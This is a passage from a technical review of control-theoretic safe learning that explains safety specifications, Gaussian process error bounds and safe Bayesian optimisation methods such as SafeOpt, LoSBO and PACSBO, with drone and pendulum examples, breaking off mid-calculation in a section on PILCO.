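# Which Controllers and Safety Requirements Control-Theoretic Safe Learning Can Handle

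## What a safety guarantee for a learned controller is made of

Control-theoretic safe learning is a field between control engineering and machine learning. Its methods use measurements from a physical system, such as a drone or a robot arm, to improve the system's controller, and they come with a mathematical proof that a stated safety requirement holds, usually both during and after learning. The controller is the rule that turns the system's measured state (positions, speeds, temperatures) into a control input (a motor torque, a valve setting). Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and error, call the controller a policy.

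Safe learning draws on control theory and reinforcement learning, which each provide part of what a safety proof needs. Control theory offers guarantees, but they apply to a model that an engineer has written down, and models of real machines are wrong somewhere. For example, nobody may have measured how the weight is distributed inside a parcel that a drone picks up. Reinforcement learning can handle badly modelled systems, but a half-trained policy may wreck the machine. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review written for both communities, points out that a safety guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. The controllers and requirements a method can handle therefore depend on what went into its proof, which is typically a description of the system, a requirement, an assumption about the model's errors, and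 a controller that is already safe in some states.

### The system and the requirement

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, write the system in a form that much of the field shares:

x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at time step t and u(t) is the input. The function h is the model known beforehand, and g is its error, the difference between the true next state and the one h predicts. In their experiment, a simulated pendulum that a motor has to hold upright, h was a linearised model with too small a mass and no friction. So g contained the missing mass, the missing friction and the nonlinearity lost in linearising. A policy π sets the input from the state, u(t) = π(x(t)). At every time step, subtracting h(x(t), u(t)) from the measured next state gives a noisy sample of g at the point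 the system has just visited.

The safety specification is the formal statement of what must hold. The simplest kind is a state constraint, such as |x| ≤ 3 or "stay in the lane"; limits on the input take the same form. Stability requires the system to settle at a target state. The usual proof finds a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step. A method that certifies stability usually also gives a region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles. A chance constraint requires a state constraint to hold with at least a stated probability. An expected-cost limit assigns a number to unsafe behaviour and caps the average total per run. Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, can express deadlines ("reach the charger within a minute"), order ("never enter the workshop before the door is shut") and repetition ("return to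 the gate again and again").

Brunke and colleagues sort constraints into three levels of strength. A constraint can be written as c(x, u, w) ≤ 0, where w stands for random disturbances.

- Level III (hard): the inequality holds at every time step.
- Level II (probabilistic): Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p at every time step, for some p below 1.
- Level I (soft): the method only encourages the inequality. It may allow c ≤ ε and add a penalty for ε to the objective, or it may limit the expected total, E[Σ c] ≤ d.

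These levels differ more than they appear to. If each step satisfies the constraint with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps stays free of violations only about 37% of the time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) also gives the joint version, in which one probability covers a whole prediction horizon. A limit on expected cost is looser still. If each violation adds 1 to the cost and the limit d is 1, a policy that violates the constraint once in every run meets the limit, and so does a policy that has no violations in 99 runs and 100 in the next.

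### Invariance and a running example

A car heading for the edge of the road at full speed satisfies the constraint of staying on the road until it crosses the edge. Safety over time requires a set of states that satisfy the constraint and that the system never leaves. A set is forward invariant under a given policy if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside. It is control-invariant if, for every state in the set, some admissible input keeps the next state in the set. If the model is imperfect, the next state must stay in the set under every model error that can't be ruled out.

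A system with a single number as its state is enough to show how this goes:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + g(x(t)), with |u| ≤ 0.5, |g| ≤ e and the constraint |x| ≤ 3

Without correction, the state grows by 20% per step. At a positive state c, the strongest correction is u = −0.5 and the worst error is g = +e, so the next state is 1.2c − 0.5 + e. This is at most c exactly when c ≤ (0.5 − e)/0.2. The same holds on the negative side, so the largest control-invariant set is |x| ≤ (0.5 − e)/0.2. This is |x| ≤ 1.0 for e = 0.3 and |x| ≤ 2.0 for e = 0.1. Even with a perfect model, the bound is only 2.5, because the motor is too weak for the rest of the permitted range.

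The state 2.5 satisfies |x| ≤ 3, but with e = 0.1 no controller can guarantee that later states will too. Even under full correction, the worst error takes the state to 2.6, 2.72, 2.86 and then 3.04, which violates the constraint at the fourth step. If g were zero, full correction would hold the state at 2.5 forever. Whether the state is recoverable therefore depends on g, which is not yet known.

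Safety also depends on the choice of controller. With e = 0.1, the linear policy u = −0.25x gives x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + g, which keeps the state within |x| ≤ 2. No other linear policy does this, because a smaller gain lets the state leave the set and a larger one needs an input larger than 0.5 in magnitude at |x| = 2. However, this policy stabilises the system poorly, since the worst-case error can hold the state near 2 indefinitely. A policy that applies u = −0.5x and cuts the result off at ±0.5 keeps the same set invariant, and from anywhere strictly inside the set it brings the state to within about 0.33 of zero. That policy is not linear, so a method that can only certify linear controllers would miss it. A method's policy class is the set of controllers it can optimise or certify.

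Classical robust control would treat e = 0.3 as fixed and use a single, unchanging controller designed for every error up to that size. Learning is meant to reduce e, and reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles the size of the safe set.

### Why data alone certify nothing

Suppose the system in the example has spent a thousand steps inside |x| ≤ 1, and the engineer wants to know whether x = 1.5 is safe. The engineer cannot tell from the measurements alone, because for any finite set of data there is a function g that fits every point and takes any chosen value at 1.5. The safety requirement also forbids visiting 1.5 to find out. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore call safe learning impossible without further assumptions, and add that in a discontinuous system a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement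 Learning*, call the problem "generally ill-posed" without prior knowledge.

The simplest assumption that helps is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast a function can change: |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′|. In the example with e = 0.3, the safe set starts as |x| ≤ 1. Suppose exact measurements at both edges give a model error of size 0.05. If L = 0.1, the error beyond the edges is at most 0.05 + 0.1(|x| − 1), and the same calculation as before extends the safe set to |x| ≤ 1.83. With the same measurements and L = 0.4, the set extends only to |x| ≤ 1.42. Without a Lipschitz constant, no measurements at the edges can extend it beyond |x| ≤ 1.

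Berkenkamp and colleagues put a Lipschitz limit on the policy too, because an abrupt controller would make the combined system abrupt even if the physics is smooth. Some neural networks satisfy such a limit. Schoellig and colleagues note that, for a network with common activation functions such as ReLU or tanh, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product grows quickly, and three layers with a norm of 2 each already give a limit of 8.

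### Gaussian processes

Many of the methods use a finer tool, the Gaussian process (GP). It is a probability distribution over functions that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every input. The engineer chooses a kernel k(z, z′), a formula for how strongly the values of the unknown function at two inputs go together; in control, an input z is a state and a control input taken together. After n measurements y of g at the points z₁ to zₙ, with noise of variance s² and a prior mean of zero, the prediction (posterior mean) and the squared uncertainty (posterior variance) are

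μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(z)

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of measured points and k(z) holds those between z and each measured point.

The GP's uncertainty band is narrow near data and widens away from it. With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²), a noise variance of 0.01 and a single measured value of 0.3 at x = 1, the GP predicts 0.297 with σ = 0.10 at x = 1 and 0.11 with σ = 0.93 at x = 2. At x = 4 the prediction is practically zero and σ is back at 1.0, as if there had been no measurement.

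The formula for σ² does not include the measured values y. With the kernel fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the measurements lie, so a badly chosen kernel can produce a narrow band around a wrong prediction, and the error can't be detected from σ. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on terrain of height 0.01 cos(18p), where p is the position. The measurements are noisy and leave out a stretch of the terrain. When the kernel settings were tuned to the data, the GP correctly widened its band over the missing stretch. With unsuitable settings, the predictions could be both biased and overconfident.

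### From an uncertainty band to a proof

Even with a suitable kernel, the band μ ± σ is no guarantee. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, show a regression example in which the true function need not lie inside it. A safety proof wants a uniform bound. Writing f = h + g for the true dynamics, and from here on μ for the prediction of f (that is, h plus the GP's prediction of g), the requirement is that with probability at least 1 − δ

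|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ βσ(z)

for all states and inputs and after any number of measurements at once. A bound for one state at a time would be too weak, because the controller picks its own way through the state space and will go wherever the prediction looks good.

How large β must be depends on the complexity of g, measured by its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains weighted sums of kernel bumps, g(z) = Σᵢ αᵢk(zᵢ, z), and their limits. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norm of a finite sum as the square root of Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ). With the kernel from the single-measurement example, one bump of height 0.086 has a norm of 0.086. Two bumps with weights +1 and −1, placed 0.1 apart, nearly cancel. Their sum also peaks at about 0.086, but its norm is 0.14 because it changes faster.

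The standard bound assumes that g lies in this space and that the engineer knows an upper limit B on its norm. Vignola and colleagues state it in the form

β = B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(d/δ)))

where d is the number of state coordinates. The quantity γ, the maximum information gain, is the largest value that ½ log det(I + s⁻²K) can take for the given number of measurements. It captures how much such measurements could possibly reveal about the function. Two measurements at the same point score 2.65 with the kernel and noise above, while two far apart score 4.62. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) describes γ as a kernel-specific measure of how hard learning is. The formula goes back to Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, who studied how to find the best of many options by noisy trials. They multiply the square root by the size of the noise, because their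 regression adds a constant close to 1 to the diagonal of K where the formulas above add s². Berkenkamp and colleagues use another variant, with 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) as the second term.

With B = 1, γ = 10, δ = 0.01 and one state coordinate, β is about 6.6. This gives a wide band, which shrinks the safe set. Suppose that in the running example the GP predicts a model error of about zero with σ = 0.05 throughout the region, so that e = βσ. The safe set is then |x| ≤ 0.85 for β = 6.6 and |x| ≤ 2.0 for β = 2. Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2 for their pendulum because the theoretical intervals were too conservative for efficient learning. They acknowledge that the safety condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but no longer at all states together. An experiment with β = 2 still provides evidence about the algorithm, but the theorem does not cover it because it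 requires the larger β.

Tighter theoretical bounds also help with this problem. Teutsch and colleagues separate the uncertainty due to missing data from the uncertainty due to noise, which the standard β combines. They tested their bound on a one-dimensional system with a known part 0.5x + u − 1 and an unknown part exp(−x²) sin(10x), where the next state had to be at least 0.05x. They counted how many of 1,000 test states had an input that each bound could certify as safe. A widely used 2013 bound by Abbasi-Yadkori certified the fewest. The new bound certified substantially more even with few measurements, and with many it did better than both older bounds in the comparison. If the noise never exceeds a known size, the guarantee can omit δ. For this case, Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, derive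 a tight deterministic bound for functions with several outputs that keeps the structure of the classic one.

Where δ remains, a "hard" constraint is guaranteed only with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof shows that the constraint holds for every model error inside the band, but the band fails to contain the true function with probability up to δ. The result therefore belongs at level II on the scale of Brunke and colleagues, though a single δ bounds the risk over the whole learning process rather than at each step.

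The newer bounds all still depend on B. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) lists a known B as a standard regularity assumption. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), which reduces the computation GPs need for predictive control, also requires a known B. Wenzel and colleagues stress that finite data yield only a lower limit on the norm, so an upper limit is rarely available in practice.

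### Somewhere safe to start

The system has to move to produce data, but there is no learned model before the first measurement. So nearly every method requires an initial safe controller or an initial safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume a policy that stabilises the system in a small neighbourhood of the target. They argue that one can often design this policy from h alone, because most models are accurate near the point they were made for and less accurate further away. Vignola and colleagues, who limit expected cost, assume that at least one policy stays below the limit by a fixed margin for every model compatible with the prior knowledge. That prior model may come from old recordings or a simulator.

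A cautious engineer picks a large B, but this assumption is then harder to satisfy, because a larger B admits more possible model errors and fewer policies are safe for all of them. In the running example, no invariant set exists once e exceeds about 0.42, because a single error can push the state from the centre to a point from which the motor is not guaranteed to bring it back. Learning would shrink e, but there is no safe set in which to start learning.

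In Berkenkamp and colleagues' original set-up, the proof covers Lipschitz policies, a stability requirement and a smooth model error, given a safe start. In their October 2026 tutorial, Schoellig and colleagues name three directions in which recent work extends the combination of learning and control.

Safe learning is being extended to systems with more dimensions. Examples range from quadrotors, where a safety filter (a component that corrects unsafe inputs) takes part in the training, to humanoid robots, where Lyapunov functions shape the reward for walking. Shaping the reward steers training towards stable behaviour but does not certify the resulting policy. Policies are also becoming more expressive. Early networks imitated an optimiser that returned one answer per state, while newer diffusion models, which generate an output by gradually refining random noise, can represent several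 good answers to the same situation. Specifications are also expanding from geometric rules, such as avoiding collisions, to common-sense requirements for everyday surroundings, where what counts as safe depends on what the objects are.

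## Tuning a few controller gains: SafeOpt

Many controllers have a fixed form with a few numbers left open. A drone's position controller, for example, may tilt the drone in proportion to its distance from the target and to its speed. An engineer must choose the two factors of proportion, called gains, and often does so by trial and error on the real machine. Bayesian optimisation automates this by fitting a GP to the results of past trials and using the GP's predictions and uncertainties to decide which gains to try next. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers in which researchers tuned parameters this way on hardware, and traces the practice back to a 2007 study of a robot's gait.

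Ordinary Bayesian optimisation may well try gains that crash the drone. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tries only gains that it can certify as safe. Whereas the GPs in the previous section modelled the error in a system's dynamics, SafeOpt's GP predicts the score of a whole trial directly from the gains, so the engineer needs no model of the dynamics. In the original version, safety meant that the performance score never fell below a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to any number of separate safety requirements and tested it on a quadrotor drone.

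### How SafeOpt picks the next trial

Let a be a set of gains, f(a) its performance and g(a) its safety score, where g(a) ≥ 0 means safe. If there are several requirements, each has its own g. To keep a robot away from an obstacle, g could be the smallest distance to the obstacle during the trial, minus the required clearance. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of f and of every g. The engineer supplies a finite list of candidate gains, at least one of which is known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L that limits how fast the scores change with the gains.

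After each trial, SafeOpt updates the GP and computes a lower limit l(a) = μ(a) − βσ(a) and an upper limit u(a) = μ(a) + βσ(a) on each score of every candidate. If an earlier trial gave a tighter limit, SafeOpt keeps that limit. It then takes four steps.

1. It computes the safe set. A candidate a′ belongs to it if, for every requirement, some a in the previous safe set has l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0.
2. It finds the safe candidates that might perform best, which are those whose upper limit on f is at least as high as the best lower limit on f in the safe set.
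3. It finds the safe candidates that might expand the set. These have u(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0 for some requirement and some a′ outside the set, so a good result there could certify a′.
4. From the candidates found in steps 2 and 3, it tries the one with the widest gap between its upper and lower limits.

In a simple example, SafeOpt tunes a single gain with candidates 0.1 apart and L = 2, and performance and safety are the same score, so f = g. It starts from a gain of 1.0, where the score lies between 0.3 and 0.5. The lower limit of 0.3 certifies every gain within 0.3/2 = 0.15, so the safe set is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The score lies between 0.1 and 0.25 at 0.9, and between 0.1 and 0.7 at 1.1. The gain 0.9 can't be the best because its upper limit is below the lower limit at 1.0, but it might still certify 0.8. The gain 1.1 might be the best and might also certify gains up to 1.4. SafeOpt tries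 1.1 next because it has the widest interval. If the trial narrows that interval to 0.45–0.55, gains within 0.225 of 1.1 become safe, which adds 1.2 and 1.3 to the set.

The proof applies the previous section's confidence bound to the scores. If B limits their RKHS norm and β has its proven value, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial satisfies every requirement. After a finite number of trials, SafeOpt also finds gains whose performance is within a chosen ε of the best it can reach safely from its starting point. The number of trials needed for this guarantee grows with the number of reachable candidates and with 1/ε². Berkenkamp and colleagues fix the kernel's settings before the first trial because refitting them to the data between trials could invalidate the confidence bound.

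### Which controllers and requirements fit

SafeOpt depends little on how the controller works internally. Berkenkamp and colleagues allow the algorithm being tuned to include computer vision, state estimation and planning. Stenger and colleagues point out that Bayesian optimisation doesn't require knowledge of the control law, as long as one can set some of its parameters and observe the effect, so it also works on proprietary controllers. However, SafeOpt can't change the controller's form, so if no values of the two gains give good flight, it will at best find the least bad pair.

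SafeOpt can tune only a small number of gains. It has to compare candidates inside the safe set with candidates outside it, so engineers usually lay a grid over the possible gains. With twenty values per gain, two gains give 400 candidates and ten gains give 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. At a million candidates per second, one pass through the larger grid would take almost four months. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes methods of this type as impractical beyond about three parameters.

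SafeOpt can handle a safety requirement if one trial can score it against a threshold. Examples are limits on the highest speed, the smallest distance to a wall or the average tracking error. Stability is harder to score because a trial lasts a limited time. Gains that cause an oscillation can pass a five-second trial if the oscillation takes a minute to build up. SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the kind of trial that the engineer designed, including its starting state, so a good score from a calm hover doesn't show that the same gains are safe in a gust.

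### The quadrotor experiments

Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 tracked by overhead cameras. They had no model of the drone's proprietary built-in controller, and tuned an outer controller that sent it tilt commands. They tuned two parameters in every experiment. Each round of calculations took less than a second on a laptop, so the drone could keep flying between trials.

The first controller was linear, with one gain for the position error and one for the velocity error. In each trial the drone had 5 seconds to move 1 metre. The score combined the errors in position, speed and tilt with the control effort, and the safety requirement excluded gains that scored significantly worse than the initial ones. Both gains could range from −0.6 to 0.1, which included positive values that were certain to crash the drone. SafeOpt started with both gains at −0.4, which made the drone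 stable but sluggish. After 30 trials it had found gains that gave a fast, smooth response, without trying any that violated the safety requirement.

Berkenkamp and colleagues then tuned the time constant and damping ratio of a second, nonlinear controller. The score was now the average distance from the target position. When they again defined safety through performance alone, SafeOpt moved to very short time constants because these move the drone fastest. But short time constants also amplify measurement noise, and the drone crashed. This performance requirement did not describe a safe flight, and no choice of β or kernel would have fixed that. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's angular velocity. With this limit, SafeOpt avoided the dangerous settings and found better ones with more damping.

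In a third task, the drone flew a circle of 1-metre radius at 1 metre per second. It had to keep its average error below 0.2 metres and stay within the same angular velocity limit, and SafeOpt again tried only settings that met both requirements. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added the speed of the circle as an extra input to the GP. Results at low speed helped predict which settings would be safe at slightly higher speeds, so they could raise the speed step by step to 1.8 metres per second. Above that speed, the tracking error exceeded its limit. The guarantee for this extension assumes that at least one safe setting is already known for every speed the drone flies.

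The algorithm on the drone differed from the one in the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, because a wrong value makes the method either unsafe or too cautious, and they found a kernel more intuitive to specify. The drone software counted gains as safe if the GP's lower limit on every safety score was at least zero. They proved that this version is still safe if β has its proven value, although it may not explore everything within reach. For the linear controller, however, they set β to 2, as in the pendulum experiment. This setting roughly limits the risk of failure in each trial, but not over all trials.

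### What happens when β is just a constant

Others made the same substitution. Fiedler and colleagues list published implementations that fixed β at 2, 3 or 4, and say that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had relied on some such heuristic. Where no unsafe trial is acceptable, tuning β on the machine can't make up for the lost guarantee, because testing a value of β could itself cause an unsafe trial.

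To test whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points and fitted a GP with the correct kernel. With β = 2, the function left the band at one or more points in about 27% of the data sets on average. This rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

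A function can leave the band without SafeOpt ever trying an unsafe point, so they also ran the algorithm itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They compared β = 2 with a modern version of the proven bound, which replaces the worst-case γ in the older formula with the information in the actual measurements. They call SafeOpt with this bound Real-β-SafeOpt. It still needs an upper limit B on the norm, so they tried a value that was too small, the correct value and one that was too large. Performance is on a scale where 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's maximum.

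| Choice of β | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Proven, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Proven, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Proven, B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The often-quoted violation rate of nearly 29% comes from the worst of the 100 functions. The average with β = 2 is about 4%, but someone tuning a real machine has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether it is a bad one. The table also shows why people use the constant. With the correct B, SafeOpt never got started in 30% of the runs because the band was too wide, and doubling B raised this to more than two thirds. The correct B produced no violations in a million runs, although δ = 0.01 would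 have allowed thousands, so even the modern bound seems quite loose.

### Where would the norm come from?

The safe rows of the table require a valid B, and Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody currently knows how to get one from ordinary engineering knowledge. They reviewed the known ways of writing the RKHS norm. For many common kernels, the norm acts like an energy that penalises rapid variation, which helps intuition but doesn't give a number. Other formulas use the function's values at finitely many points, but they give only a lower bound on the norm and need exact values, while the engineer has only noisy measurements. A control engineer may know that a motor's response can't change by more than a certain amount per unit of gain, but no known method converts that limit into a value of B.

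Choosing a huge B to be on the safe side doesn't work well either. As the table shows, the algorithm tends to get stuck. And without a feel for the norm, an engineer can't judge whether 20 is generous or reckless. The kernel can be wrong as well. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed that the function varied over distances four times as long as it really did, violations returned. (They report them in 12.57% of all runs but only 9.43% of runs on the worst function, figures that can't both be right.)

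They conclude that SafeOpt in practice has been a cautious method, without the strict guarantee of its theorem. Caution is often enough. If a crash only ends a trial and the robot can get up again, they recommend methods that accept a few crashes in return for bolder exploration. The lack of a strict guarantee is a problem for machines that one crash would destroy, which are the ones SafeOpt was meant for.

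### LoSBO: safety from a slope limit

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the GP out of the safety argument altogether. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring a safety score y at gains a, it adds every a′ with

y − E − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

to the safe set. Suppose the measured margin is 0.6, the noise never exceeds 0.1 and L = 2. The true margin at a is then at least 0.5, and it can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so all gains within 0.5/2 = 0.25 are safe. That is essentially the whole proof. It holds with certainty, with no δ, provided that L and E are correct and the starting gains are safe.

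LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which safe gains to try, but a bad GP can now only waste trials. Engineers can therefore choose β and the kernel freely and even change them during the run. In the experiments above, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than every version in the table. However, it loses SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best reachable gains. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, though they did not encounter any.

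These results depend on a good value of L. The experimenters had generated the functions themselves, so they could compute L by taking the steepest slope and adding 10%. On a real machine, L may be wrong too. If the true constant in the example were 4, the margin could be gone at a distance of 0.125, and half of the supposedly safe radius might be unsafe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. L can't be estimated on the machine, because the measurements for the estimate would already have to be safe.

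The two groups disagree about which quantity an engineer can sensibly specify. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant and relied on the kernel, while Fiedler's group did the reverse. Fiedler's group seems to have the better case where safety is strict, because the Lipschitz constant is a limit on slope, which has units and which an engineer can compare with a simulation or a data sheet. However, a slope limit on a trial's score is less familiar than one on a physical quantity. A small change in gain can also make a stable drone unstable, and the score may then drop very steeply.

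Measurement noise can cause false alarms near the edge of the safe set, where the true score may be just above zero while the measured score is below it. The gains are safe, but an operator would see a violation and might hit the emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling the noise limit E to avoid this, as they did in their experiments. In the example, doubling E would reduce the safe radius from 0.25 to 0.2.

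### Estimating the norm, or doing without it

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) argue in *PACSBO* that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown as well. Their algorithm keeps SafeOpt's GP bound and estimates B from the data. The norm of the GP's prediction is easy to compute, but it tends to approach the true norm from below, so using it as B would make SafeOpt explore too aggressively. They therefore train a small neural network to estimate the true norm from the norm of the prediction so far and the density of the measurements. They train it on artificial functions whose norms they know.

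PACSBO then checks the guess by generating many random functions that fit the measurements and computing their norms. It accepts a guess at least as large as the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. Otherwise it generates more functions, and if the guess still fails, it multiplies the guess by a safety factor. For a test function with a norm of 1, the smallest acceptable guess was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. PACSBO also estimates separate norms for the region around past trials, where the function may be smoother than elsewhere, and this lets it explore faster.

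The theorem does not require a known B, but it assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the true one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate this assumption. It is as hard to verify as B itself, because it compares the unknown norm with a quantity that depends on how the engineer generates the random functions. The theorem also covers only one estimate at a time. Each estimate in the experiments had a 10% allowance for error, so the allowances add up to 100% after ten rounds.

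Even so, an estimate can be corrected, unlike a fixed guess. In a simulation where the true norm was 2, SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried unsafe points, while PACSBO stayed safe after starting from a similarly optimistic assumption. On a real Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm, PACSBO tuned two gains without a failure in 15 samples. These results are encouraging, but each is a single demonstration, whereas the table above is based on a million runs. Tokmak and colleagues left a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work. *Safe Exploration in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), a successor, gives such a proof for an algorithm that estimates the norm.

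Conformal versions of safe Bayesian optimisation don't need the norm bound B or a well-chosen kernel. They use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that adjusts an uncertainty band according to its past errors. The band widens after a violation and can narrow again after safe trials, which keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below a level that the engineer chooses. This level can't be zero. At 5%, a run of 100 trials may contain five unsafe ones, which would be acceptable for a robot that falls onto a mat but not for an aircraft.

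Scenario-based bounds use samples in place of some assumptions about the noise. Suppose an engineer repeats a safe trial 459 times and records the largest measurement error. If the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the engineer can be 99% confident that a new error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding that value. The bound works for heavy-tailed noise, which SafeOpt's theorem excludes, and it could provide an approximate E for LoSBO. However, it assumes that the noise stays the same at untried gains. It also doesn't bound the score at those gains, so the engineer still needs a limit on the score function's norm or slope.

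### More gains, and safe gains on the far side of unsafe ones

LoSBO's safe set is simple enough to search without the grid. Each measurement certifies a ball of gains around it, and the safe set is the union of these balls. Fiedler and colleagues use this in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB, which searches each ball with a standard optimiser for the point where μ + βσ is highest. On functions of one variable, it did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. They also compared it with random search on test functions of two, six and ten variables.

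Each ball covers a smaller share of the possible settings as the number of gains grows. If every gain ranges from 0 to 1, a ball with a radius of 0.25 covers about 20% of the settings for two gains, but only about 0.0002% for ten. Removing the grid saves computing time, but exploring the whole safe region can still take a very large number of trials. Some researchers have instead searched along one line at a time, a method that Fiedler's group report was used to tune a particle accelerator. Others have replaced the grid with a swarm of moving candidates, for which the safety guarantee is only heuristic.

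SafeOpt can also miss the best gain when the safe gains form separate regions. Suppose that gains from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 are safe, but those between 2 and 3 make the system unstable. Starting from 1.5, SafeOpt extends its safe set towards 2 and stops there, even if the best gain is 3.5. GoSafe, which Dominik Baumann and colleagues introduced in 2021, can cross such gaps. As Fiedler and colleagues note, its safety mechanism takes the system's motion into account so that it can use a backup controller. GoSafe tries a gain outside the certified set and monitors the state during the trial. If the state comes too close to the edge of the region where the backup controller is known to work, the backup takes over. Unlike SafeOpt, GoSafe needs fast measurements of the state and knowledge of where the backup works. A later version, GoSafeOpt, was designed for systems with more dimensions.

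No one yet knows which of these variants works best on real machines. Stenger and colleagues describe Bayesian optimisation as an established way to tune controllers, but they find that control and robotics still lack standard test problems and systematic comparisons. As a first step, they have published TuneControl, a small set of tuning tasks, and they invite other researchers to add to it.

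## Predicting whole trajectories with a Gaussian process: linear and radial-basis policies

SafeOpt reduces each trial to one score per requirement, which discards most of the information about how the system moved. A five-second trial, recorded ten times a second, gives 50 measurements of the system's state. PILCO (Probabilistic Inference for Learning Control), which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011, fits a GP model of the dynamics to all of these measurements. It predicts from this model how a policy would perform, without running it, and improves the policy using those predictions. This lets it tune hundreds of policy parameters with about a minute of data or less.

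PILCO does not guarantee safety, but a method that predicts whole trajectories can also estimate, before a policy runs on the machine, how likely that policy is to leave a safe region.

### How PILCO learns

Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe the method as a loop:

1. Apply random inputs to the system and record what happens.
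2. Fit a GP that predicts the change in the state from the current state and input.
3. Start from a Gaussian distribution over initial states and predict the distribution of the state at every step up to a horizon T.
4. Add up the expected costs, J(θ) = Σ E[c(x(t))], where θ stands for the policy's parameters.
5. Compute the gradient of J, adjust θ, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until J stops improving.
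6. Run the policy on the real system, add the new data and return to step 2.

The cost c is close to 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away. Far from the target, this shape favours policies with uncertain outcomes, because a wide distribution has a better chance of reaching the low-cost region than a narrow one. PILCO therefore explores without being explicitly programmed to. This speeds up learning, but a cautious method would favour policies with more certain outcomes.

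The predictions have to include the model's uncertainty. In a simulated task where a cart must swing up a pendulum and balance it, PILCO succeeded in about 95% of tests. When Deisenroth and colleagues used only the GP's mean prediction, PILCO never succeeded. On a real cart and pendulum, PILCO needed 17.5 seconds of data. It also learned to balance a simulated unicycle with 12 state coordinates from about 30 seconds of riding, and the policy kept the unicycle upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs.

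### One prediction step by hand

At a known state, the GP's prediction of the next state is Gaussian. After one step, the state is uncertain, and the GP's mean and variance depend on its value. Averaging the predictions over all possible states gives a distribution that is generally not Gaussian and has no simple formula. PILCO replaces it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, which is called moment matching.

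The running example shows the calculation. With the policy u = −0.25x, and ignoring the motor's limit, the system is x(t+1) = 0.95x(t) + g(x(t)). Suppose that the GP has seen only the single model error of 0.3 at x = 1, with the same kernel and noise as before. Its prediction and variance for g are then

μ(x) = 0.297 exp(−(x − 1)²) and σ²(x) = 1 − 0.990 exp(−2(x − 1)²)

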